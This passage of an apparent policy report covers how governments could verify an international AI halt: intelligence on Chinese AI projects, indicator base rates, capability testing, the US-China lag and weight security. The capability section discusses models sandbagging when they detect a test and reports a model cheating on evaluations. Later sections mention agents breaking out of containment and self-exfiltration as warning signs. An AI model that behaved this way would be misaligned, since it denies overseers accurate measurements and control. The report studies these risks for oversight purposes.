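Suppose an agency follows 20,000 experts, and 10% of them drop out of public view each year because they retire, change careers or join a secretive company. A secret project that recruited 200 people would only raise the number of disappearances that year from 2,000 to 2,200. Analysts would do better to look for patterns that ordinary careers rarely produce, such as a dozen specialists in one narrow subject going quiet in the same month. Outside researchers could measure how often experts go quiet for ordinary reasons by following a few thousand authors at American companies, whose reasons are much easier to learn.

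Tracking people will also become less useful as AI systems take over the research. Copies of a model don't attend conferences or change jobs, and Scher expects them to be much harder to detect than human researchers.

Suspicion can also harm the United States, because many of its leading AI researchers come from China. In the 1950s, American officials held the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen under suspicion for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile program.

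Under an agreement, inspectors could ask researchers what they had been working on. Barnett and Scher suggest an international interview program, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but having an official in the room would also make a frank answer less likely.

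### What Washington has ordered

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) publishes a yearly assessment of threats to the United States. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* quotes the 2025 edition's judgment that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 edition calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the 2026 edition keeps the 2030 date, which was already public because the Chinese government announced its goal for 2030 in 2017. These judgments do not establish whether China's leaders want to build superintelligence.

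The White House has twice asked the agencies to gather intelligence on foreign AI. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that they "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects", working with CAISI and the Department of Energy. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for prioritizing this work, which covers foreign chips, models, applications and policies. The memorandum also requires the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more specific instructions.

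Congress has paid more attention to how American agencies use and protect AI than to foreign AI projects. The intelligence provisions on AI in the defense act for fiscal year 2026 cover subjects such as theft, testing standards and removing DeepSeek from government systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). However, another part of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires a Pentagon committee to assess any pursuit of artificial general intelligence by adversaries. The term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. A proposal in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial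 Submissions Senate* (2026) would add a similar assessment to the annual report on China's military, which would let outsiders compare the assessments from year to year.

The intelligence bills for fiscal year 2027 follow the same pattern. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a bill in July that would expand the agencies' own use of frontier models and improve their handling of open-source intelligence. The Senate bill would add resources to recruit officers and collect more intelligence on adversaries in general, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

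The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also directs the Director of National Intelligence to report to the president and Congress at least 90 days before the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. The Director's report must mainly cover the other country's export controls and the danger of American technology spreading further. Its only item about checking compliance applies to export licenses, and it doesn't have to address whether American agencies could detect cheating on the agreement. Adding a question about detection would make the agencies state, before anyone signed, which violations they expected to catch. The 90-day wait could be a problem if governments wanted an agreement in an emergency.

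### One organization for Chinese technology

In the joint mission organization that IFP proposes, NSA, CIA and FBI staff would share computer systems and access rights, so information from one kind of source could guide collection from another. For example, if an intercepted email showed that a laboratory's computer contractor was unhappy at work, a CIA officer could approach him, and he could explain which of the laboratory's servers the NSA should try to reach. IFP's list of targets includes the laboratories' computer systems and the companies that service them.

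IFP wants analysts with access to all raw intercepts and source reports to warn senior officials when Chinese AI development is about to pose a serious risk, when someone is getting around the export controls, and when a developer or government is ignoring its commitments on managing risk. The president would set this up through a classified memorandum, though the annex to NSPM-11 may already do part of this.

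The strongest objection to pooling raw reports is that it would let a single traitor or hacker do far more damage. Agencies normally restrict these reports to protect their sources. They could remove sources' identities before sharing the reports, but analysts sometimes need to know who a source is to decide whether to believe him.

Shared access also won't help analysts who can't tell a routine experiment from a new training method. IFP suggests hiring private specialists, NSPM-11 orders officials to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government, and the Senate bill would create a fellowship for intelligence staff at technology companies.

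That bill also includes a task force to coordinate warning of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which could serve as a model for IFP's organization. But military analysts already know to look for the ships, fuel and troop movements that an invasion requires, while no comparable, tested list of signs exists for a secret AI project.

### Why most alarms would be false

Warning analysts list the steps a rival would probably take before an action the analysts fear, and then watch for those steps, which they call indicators. Even a fairly accurate indicator can produce mostly false alarms if the action is rare.

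Suppose 20 of 1,000 suspected sites (2%) contain a hidden banned project, and an indicator flags 80% of those sites and 10% of the others. It would flag 16 sites with a banned project and 98 without one, so only 14% of the 114 flagged sites would have a banned project.

A second indicator with the same error rates helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. On average it fires for 12.8 of the 16 real projects and 9.8 of the 98 innocent sites, so when both fire they are right 57% of the time. The calculation is easier in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a site is guilty are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Each alarm multiplies them by 80/10, or 8, so that

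odds after n alarms = 8ⁿ ÷ 49

The table shows the chance that a site is guilty after one, two and three independent alarms, for different base rates.

| Share of sites that are guilty | One alarm | Two alarms | Three alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 11% | 51% |
| 2% | 14% | 57% | 91% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 99% |

From the same two alarms, one analyst could put the chance that China cheated at 11% and another at 94%, because they started with different estimates of how often it cheats. Better indicators would narrow the gap, but nobody has good evidence for the base rate.

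Waiting for both alarms also misses more real projects, since both go off for only 64% of them. Acting on either one would catch 96% but also flag about 186 innocent sites. The right choice depends on the planned response, because a 14% chance that a site has a real project justifies another satellite pass but not a public accusation.

Independent indicators are hard to find. Suppose one indicator is that a laboratory's researchers have stopped publishing, and another is that its managers have banned foreign travel. A company protecting trade secrets might do both. If half of the innocent sites that trigger the first indicator also trigger the second, a double alarm is correct only 21% of the time. Agencies could measure this overlap by testing their indicators on American and allied companies that agreed to take part, because those companies could later reveal what they had actually been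 doing.

### Soviet germ weapons and Iraq

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its germ weapons program, partly under a civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. American officials grew suspicious after an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

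Much of this carries over to AI. Satellites could photograph the Soviet buildings, but similar equipment makes both vaccines and weapons, and it took an insider to explain what was happening inside. Satellite photographs of a data center would also leave its use unclear. But AI may be easier to monitor, because an agreement could provide for routine inspections, which the 1972 convention did not, and a large training run needs far more electricity than a germ laboratory.

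The Soviet case gives little reason to expect a whistleblower from a secret AI project. If 30,000 people worked in the program for 15 years before Pasechnik left, it produced one senior defector in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, an AI project with 500 staff would last an average of 900 years before someone defected, or 90 years if only a tenth of the Soviet staff knew enough to matter. One case can't support a precise estimate, and AI staff may be more willing to defect if they fear superintelligence, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests. But automating research would leave fewer staff who could defect.

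American agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them years earlier. Much of the evidence about biological weapons came from an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, whose claims reached Washington in about 100 reports. He later admitted lying. Because those reports all relied on him, they amounted to a single indicator in the terms of the example above, and anyone who treated them as independent would have overestimated the strength of the evidence.

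The analysts also took missing evidence as a sign of skillful hiding, partly because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. The same reasoning could make a secret Chinese AI project impossible to disprove. With the indicator in the example, the chance that a site is guilty falls from 2% to 0.45% if it sets off no alarm, so analysts should treat the lack of an alarm as some evidence of innocence. The Senate bill would write into law the analytic standards that agencies adopted after Iraq, which require analysts to explain how sure they are and to consider alternatives.

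Scher suggests offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families, and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Such offers would attract more reports, including invented ones like Curveball's. MIRI's draft adds that governments may see these offers as paying their citizens to betray them. However, an AI informant can bring code or logs, which experts can check more easily than Curveball's story about mobile laboratories.

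Intelligence errors about China would last longer than errors about Iraq did. Investigators could search Iraq because the United States had occupied it, but nobody will occupy China to settle a dispute.

### Evidence that works only once

A government with proof of a violation may be unable to reveal it without exposing its source. The other side can stop using a channel once it sees an intercepted message published, and it can use details from a meeting to help identify the person who leaked them. In 1986, President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya partly by describing intercepted Libyan messages, and Libya reportedly then changed its codes.

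An international agreement could make this harder. The technical body in MIRI's draft would depend mainly on member governments for key intelligence, and representatives of some of those governments would work there. If the US reported a hidden Chinese site, Beijing might learn of the tip before inspectors reached the site.

Agencies can often use secret evidence to find evidence that isn't secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee says in its report that China and Russia have both secretly tested nuclear weapons since they signed the test ban treaty in 1996. It says that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, part of the treaty's monitoring network, detected one Chinese test on June 22, 2020. Naming the station revealed no secret, because China already knew it was there. The committee cites no detection for the other tests, so readers have to trust its claims about them.

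Inspections could supply the same kind of public evidence about AI. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever done so. One likely reason is that finding nothing would be embarrassing, and the base rates above suggest that inspections would often find nothing. An AI agreement could make short-notice visits routine and select some sites at random, so that a visit wouldn't amount to an accusation.

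For some violations, the only proof would still be secret. Agencies could decide in advance which violations are serious enough to reveal that proof, even if it means losing a source. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips probably is, while a small breach at a declared site almost certainly isn't.

### Misreading China's intentions

China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is consistent with either racing to superintelligence or putting ordinary AI into factories, hospitals and weapons as fast as possible. Both plans involve large data centers, heavy state support and close ties between companies and the military, so agencies can't tell them apart using most of what satellites and procurement records show. China's leaders may not have decided between the two, in which case even a source who attends their meetings could only report that they are still debating it.

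Mistakes about a rival's aims can start a race. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found German scientists' papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but by then the American project was too far along to stop because of this discovery.

Good intelligence can also provide reassurance. MIRI's draft treats it partly as a way to correct the false belief that breaking an agreement would be advantageous. For this, agencies have to look for danger and also for signs of restraint, such as a laboratory delaying a model after a failed safety test or officials arguing for limits in private. NSPM-11 may make this less likely, because it tells agencies to prioritize foreign AI policies "that pose a threat" to the United States. A Chinese order to slow down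 a risky project would be among the most useful things for an American negotiator to know about, but agencies might give it low priority because it poses no threat.

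## Measuring what AI systems can do and how far ahead the United States is

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can run them on its own servers and compare them with American ones without relying on intelligence gathering. A government needs tests like these to know when AI systems are getting close to a dangerous ability, so that it can halt before a disaster. It also needs them to judge how soon its rivals would catch up if it halted before they agreed to do the same.

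### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Testers choose tasks whose results they can check, give the model tools and a limited number of tokens, and count how often it succeeds. To test dangerous abilities, they use safe imitations of real tasks. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models best at cyberattacks averaged 28.5.

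The average doesn't show that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. One success proves that a model can do something, but failures don't prove that it can't, because it might succeed on another attempt, with different tools, or with a larger budget. If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, three attempts will all fail 73% of the time (0.9³), and ten will all fail 35% of the time. A capability evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

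That bound applies to the task, which may be easier than a real attack. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a way in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone gave it initial access. That falls well short of showing that it could break into a bank.

### Why scores can be too low

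Small details affect elicitation, the testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. For the mathematics tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers used a prompt from Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer. The prompt only told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, but scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Safeguards can also lower scores, because a model that refuses to write an attack gets the same mark as one that can't. CAISI therefore tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models, although anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove that model's refusals. The token budget also matters, because a foreign intelligence service could use far more tokens on one target than CAISI uses on one test question.

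Sandbagging is deliberately scoring low on a test. A developer that expects regulators to act at a certain score has a reason to keep its model below it. A Chinese developer might want to avoid tighter export controls, and an American one might want to avoid a delay. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, by installing software in its diesel cars that recognized a test and cut pollution during it. A model could also sandbag without its developer's knowledge if training had given it a goal that a low score would serve and it could tell when it was being tested.

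Testers can look for inconsistencies, such as a model that writes excellent software but fails at easy security problems. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its scores rise more than such brief training should explain. The second check usually requires the model's weights, so CAISI could use it on an open-weight Chinese model but not on a closed one.

Neither check can prove that a model has no hidden capabilities, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such checks fail on frontier models. A government laboratory could measure the failure rate by training some models to underperform, mixing them with ordinary ones, and asking a separate team to pick them out.

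### Cheating, leaked questions and tests that are too easy

Scores can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model violated instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. A model that cheats may have less of the skill being tested than its score suggests, so testers have to check how it reached its answers.

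Another cause is contamination, which happens when a test's questions end up in a model's training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The open-weight models were roughly 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. Contamination could explain the difference, but it could also be that developers tuned their models for well-known tests or that the private tests happen to measure harder skills.

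A test saturates when the best models get almost everything right, and its scores can then make China seem to have caught up with the United States. On a set of 58 high-school mathematics problems, CAISI scored the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 97.8% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 95.0%, a difference of less than two problems. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

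Testers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the old and new scores aren't comparable. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with this by setting the best score in each era of models to 100 and scoring the other models against it. This shows how close the other models are to the leader, but not how fast the leader is improving.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST, its parent agency. CAISI (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, gives the clearest account of the method. It covers cyberattacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the tests before it saw any results, and reproduced one of the developer's own scores to check it was running the model properly.

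To combine the tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

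| Test | Skill | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | High-school mathematics | 96% | 96% |

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek reported that its model matched American models that were only two months older. The six-month difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's report leaves out the first three tests in the table, where its model does worst.

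CAISI's figure also depends on how the fields are weighted. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, but a government worried mainly about cyberattacks would give cyber more weight. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, but in cyber skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

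Assessments of Kimi K3 differed more sharply. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published cyber results showing that Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 browser-hacking tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Both findings can be true, but the headline was wrong about hacking, one of the skills that national security agencies care about most.

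### Three months, six or eight

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so people often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between the countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores each open-weight model on a general index and finds the date when a public closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

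The lag depends on the date when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day, although neither model changed, and it will drop again when a better open-weight model appears. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from October 23. The lag was 52 days on that date, which is the better one for comparing countries.

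Epoch AI's researchers use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the gap since January. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used a cyber version of the index and tested GLM-5.3, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses the institute's own tests and finds that the gap was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. IFP bases its figure for Chinese and open-weight models on historical trends.

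| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model with earlier closed ones, general index | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models with closed ones, ECI | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |
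| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models, five fields | 8 months |
| IFP, August 2026 | Chinese and open-weight models with the frontier, past trends | 8 months |

The longer estimates are probably the better guide for a government worried about dangerous abilities, because they rely more on private tests or on cyber skills, but they may be slightly out of date. IFP expected Chinese organizations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and a model that can build the same kind of attack as Mythos Preview isn't necessarily as good at it. However, CAISI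 assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which makes their account easier to believe.

A 93-day lead, at the low end, would be too short for the United States to halt first and then negotiate, because the 90-day notice in the Senate's intelligence bill alone would use up almost all of it. An eight-month lead would leave time for talks if someone had already prepared them. IFP thinks better controls on chips and copying could, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years.

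China might also slow down if American companies stopped releasing new models for it to learn from, in which case catching up would take longer than the lag suggests. Researchers could test this by checking whether Chinese progress slows during long gaps between American releases.

### Turning index points into months

An index gives the gap in points, and policymakers usually want it in months. The simplest conversion is

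months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a Chinese model that scored 169 would be about 4.3 months behind Claude Fable 5.2 (12 × 5 ÷ 14).

The conversion from points to months is imprecise, because the same gap can correspond to different lags. Edwards and Emberson found that an average gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of four months, but the formula gives 6.9 months. They also say that 8 points is about the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI roughly eight months. When a matching model exists, looking back to its date is the better method because it captures every jump and pause along the way, whereas the formula uses an average pace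 over two years.

When progress is faster, each point of a gap also represents fewer months. If the best score rose by 28 points a year, a 5-point gap would represent only 2.1 months, even though the difference in ability would be the same. A negotiator who needs time should therefore ask for the gap in months, while a general who wants to know whose systems would win should ask for it in points or, better, ask for the results on the particular task.

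### Models that stay inside the companies

Public tests miss models that companies use but haven't released. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If American companies keep a new model private for an average of a months and Chinese companies for b months, then

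true lead = public lag + a − b

Suppose Chinese models publicly lag American ones by three months, and American companies release a model four months after it first reaches its release score, while Chinese companies take one month. The true American lead would be six months. Outsiders don't know either delay. A government could learn the American delay by asking companies when each model first reached its release score, but it would have to learn the Chinese delay from intelligence.

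Executive Order 14409 of 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives government officials access to leading American models up to 30 days before release. It also provides for classified benchmarking. IFP says that early access can help defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers have the same model. But a company may start using a model internally months before officials get access, so the framework reveals little about what companies' newest internal models can do.

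The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risks but apparently leaves out open-weight ones. CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models separately, usually after their release. Its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the weights became publicly available.

There are good reasons to keep some of the testing secret. Published questions can leak into training data, and a realistic test of weapons knowledge would be dangerous to publish. But as of early November, officials would not release any information on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests are good, and a classified result would be hard to use as public grounds for a halt. CAISI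 already uses a workable compromise for PortBench, keeping the tasks private but publishing a description of the test and the scores.

### How much AI research AI already does

Models kept inside companies matter most if they are speeding up AI research, because capabilities could then advance quickly before the public saw anything. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" is a matter of judgment, so the increase is more informative than the level.

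A share of the work is also not a speed. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. If each step has to wait for the one before it, research speeds up by at most

1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automating 26% of AI research would speed it up by a factor of 1.35, if the automated work took no time. The factor would be 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so the last few percent matter far more than the first ninety. METR's forecast of over 99% automation by 2032 is therefore a much stronger claim than it sounds. The real speedup would be smaller than 100, because AI also takes time to do the work and experiments need chips. IFP says that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate, if research runs short of data or computing power or yields diminishing returns.

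Forecasts like these draw on measurements of models' time horizons. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. IFP reports that time horizons double roughly every seven months. At that rate, going from one working day to one working month would take about 4.4 doublings, or 31 months. But research also involves choosing which experiments are worth running, and IFP finds the evidence about that less clear.

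IFP lists what companies would have to disclose for outsiders to judge any of this:

- how much better their internal models are than their public ones
- how the computing power for experiments divides between those designed by AI and those designed by people
- how often a person reviews or corrects the AI's work, for each kind of task
- how the number of human researchers is changing
- how much of each model's improvement came from pre-training, reinforcement learning, better methods or better data

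Companies disclose little of this, and neither federal nor state law requires much more. IFP wants them to publish it voluntarily and would legally require only information about managing risk. Voluntary publication seems too weak for the first item, because a company with a large private lead has the most to lose by revealing it. CAISI could collect that figure from each company in confidence and publish only an industry average.

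Even complete records wouldn't show how much faster AI makes research, but a company could measure this by randomly assigning its newest model to half of a few hundred similar research tasks and comparing how long the two halves took. It would have to repeat the trial with each new model and include tasks that take weeks, since a model may save hours on a short task but no time on a long one.

### Evidence that could justify a halt before harm

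Waiting for proof of danger means waiting for the harm, so a government that wants to prevent a disaster has to act on weaker evidence and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs F, a failure to halt when it was necessary costs M, and p is the probability that a halt is necessary. Halting has the lower expected cost when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the government should halt once p passes 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%. MIRI's team, which thinks extinction is at stake, would therefore halt on evidence that someone mainly worried about delayed cures would find too weak, even if both agreed on p.

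A shorter halt has a smaller F, which makes it somewhat easier for them to agree. Modest evidence can justify a two-week stop to repeat a test, because it causes little disruption, while a moratorium lasting decades needs a great deal of evidence. False alarms would be frequent at the first stage. If testers examined 20 models a year for 10 dangerous abilities, and each test gave a false alarm 5% of the time, they would get about ten a year. A repeat test with new questions would cut that to one every two years if its errors were independent of the first test's, but it would also miss some real dangers.

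The trigger for a halt also has to be set well below the dangerous level. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, tests with weak elicitation measure only half of a model's true horizon, and six months pass between a test and an enforced stop. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 1.8-fold in those six months. The trigger should then be a measured horizon of 160 ÷ (2 × 1.8), or about 44 hours. People who doubt that progress will continue will see a halt at 44 hours as a false alarm, and a successful halt may leave no proof that the danger was real.

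Demonstrations and real incidents would persuade more people than a benchmark score. If a model copied itself out of a sealed test network, and did it again while skeptics watched, the result would be hard to dismiss. Real incidents are even more persuasive. The breakout by OpenAI's agents in July led the company to pause its training, which no benchmark had done. But relying on incidents is risky because the first serious one may not be small.

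Proof that a leading model was sandbagging would justify at least a temporary stop, even if all its scores were low, because the scores would no longer be reassuring. The government would need to show only that nobody could tell whether the model was dangerous. This would reverse the burden of proof, and companies would object to that, but regulators already do the same with new drugs, which stay off the market until their makers show that they are safe and effective.

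A joint halt would require China to believe the evidence too, and it has no reason to trust a classified American test. Washington and Beijing could start with an open-weight model, since laboratories in both countries can run the same file. Each could test the model for the same ability and compare scores, as UK AISI and CAISI already do. If the results differed, they could find out why before any decision depended on them.

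## Keeping model weights and training methods from spreading

A halt works only if governments can find everyone who is able to build or run a dangerous model, and a leak can make that impossible. Shutting down the developer's data center doesn't affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might one day have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones, and expect the deletion to be hard to verify. Governments can't take back a leaked training method either, and everyone who learns it needs less compute for training than before.

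Dangerous capabilities can spread if someone steals a model's weights or training methods, if the developer releases the model openly, or if someone trains another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

### How much spread a halt could survive

Barnett and Scher ask what level of spread would make an off switch infeasible. They suggest treating a model as too dangerous to spread if it makes AI research five times faster, as one possible test. At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴, MIRI's limit, after about 53 months. If a leaked model let its holders improve methods five times as fast, this would take about 11 months. The real speedup would probably be smaller, because experiments need chips and a group in hiding has few.

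Researchers could start with today's open-weight models, measuring how many chips each one needs, how much it speeds up a small team's AI research, and how much it helps a novice with a dangerous task. Intelligence agencies would estimate how long they need to find a cluster with that many chips. A halt becomes infeasible once groups with the model could cross the danger threshold before anyone found them.

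How much a leak matters also depends on who has the model. Barnett and Scher point out that expert help with biological weapons could make terrorists much more dangerous while adding little to what a state can already do. A halt could probably survive a theft by one government, because that government can sign an agreement and guard its copy. The halt would be much harder to enforce if the weights were on the internet.

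The least secure developer matters most. If five companies have comparable models, each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is 41% in one year (1 − 0.9⁵) and 79% over three years.

### Theft of weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both companies had shared the weights with outsiders, and someone passed them on. RAND lists no theft by a state, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

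RAND identified 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. A strong defense against one method does little against the others. RAND therefore groups protections into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacks it should mostly stop | Resources behind one attack | Examples of added protection |
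|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage of weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Software that makes weights hard to copy, an insider-threat program |
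| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage with no outside connection, supervision of everyone with access |

Insiders usually have much less money than the SL3 row suggests, but they already have access. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

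Limiting a site's outgoing data can give guards time to notice someone stealing a model's weights. A frontier model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, and copying a terabyte at one megabyte a second takes about 12 days. But a site that sends users a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs four megabytes a second, and a thief who took over that connection could copy a terabyte in about three days. The limit is therefore most useful for a model that isn't serving the public, such as one locked away during a halt.

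The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, points out that companies don't publish their security levels and says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2. IFP wrote in August 2026 that AI companies can't prevent well-resourced state-backed attackers from stealing their weights. If so, the companies are below SL4.

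Reaching the top security level will take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls intended to reach it by 2028 or 2029, beginning with the facilities, hardware and workforce that take longest to prepare. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, so the models most worth stealing could exist before these controls are in place.

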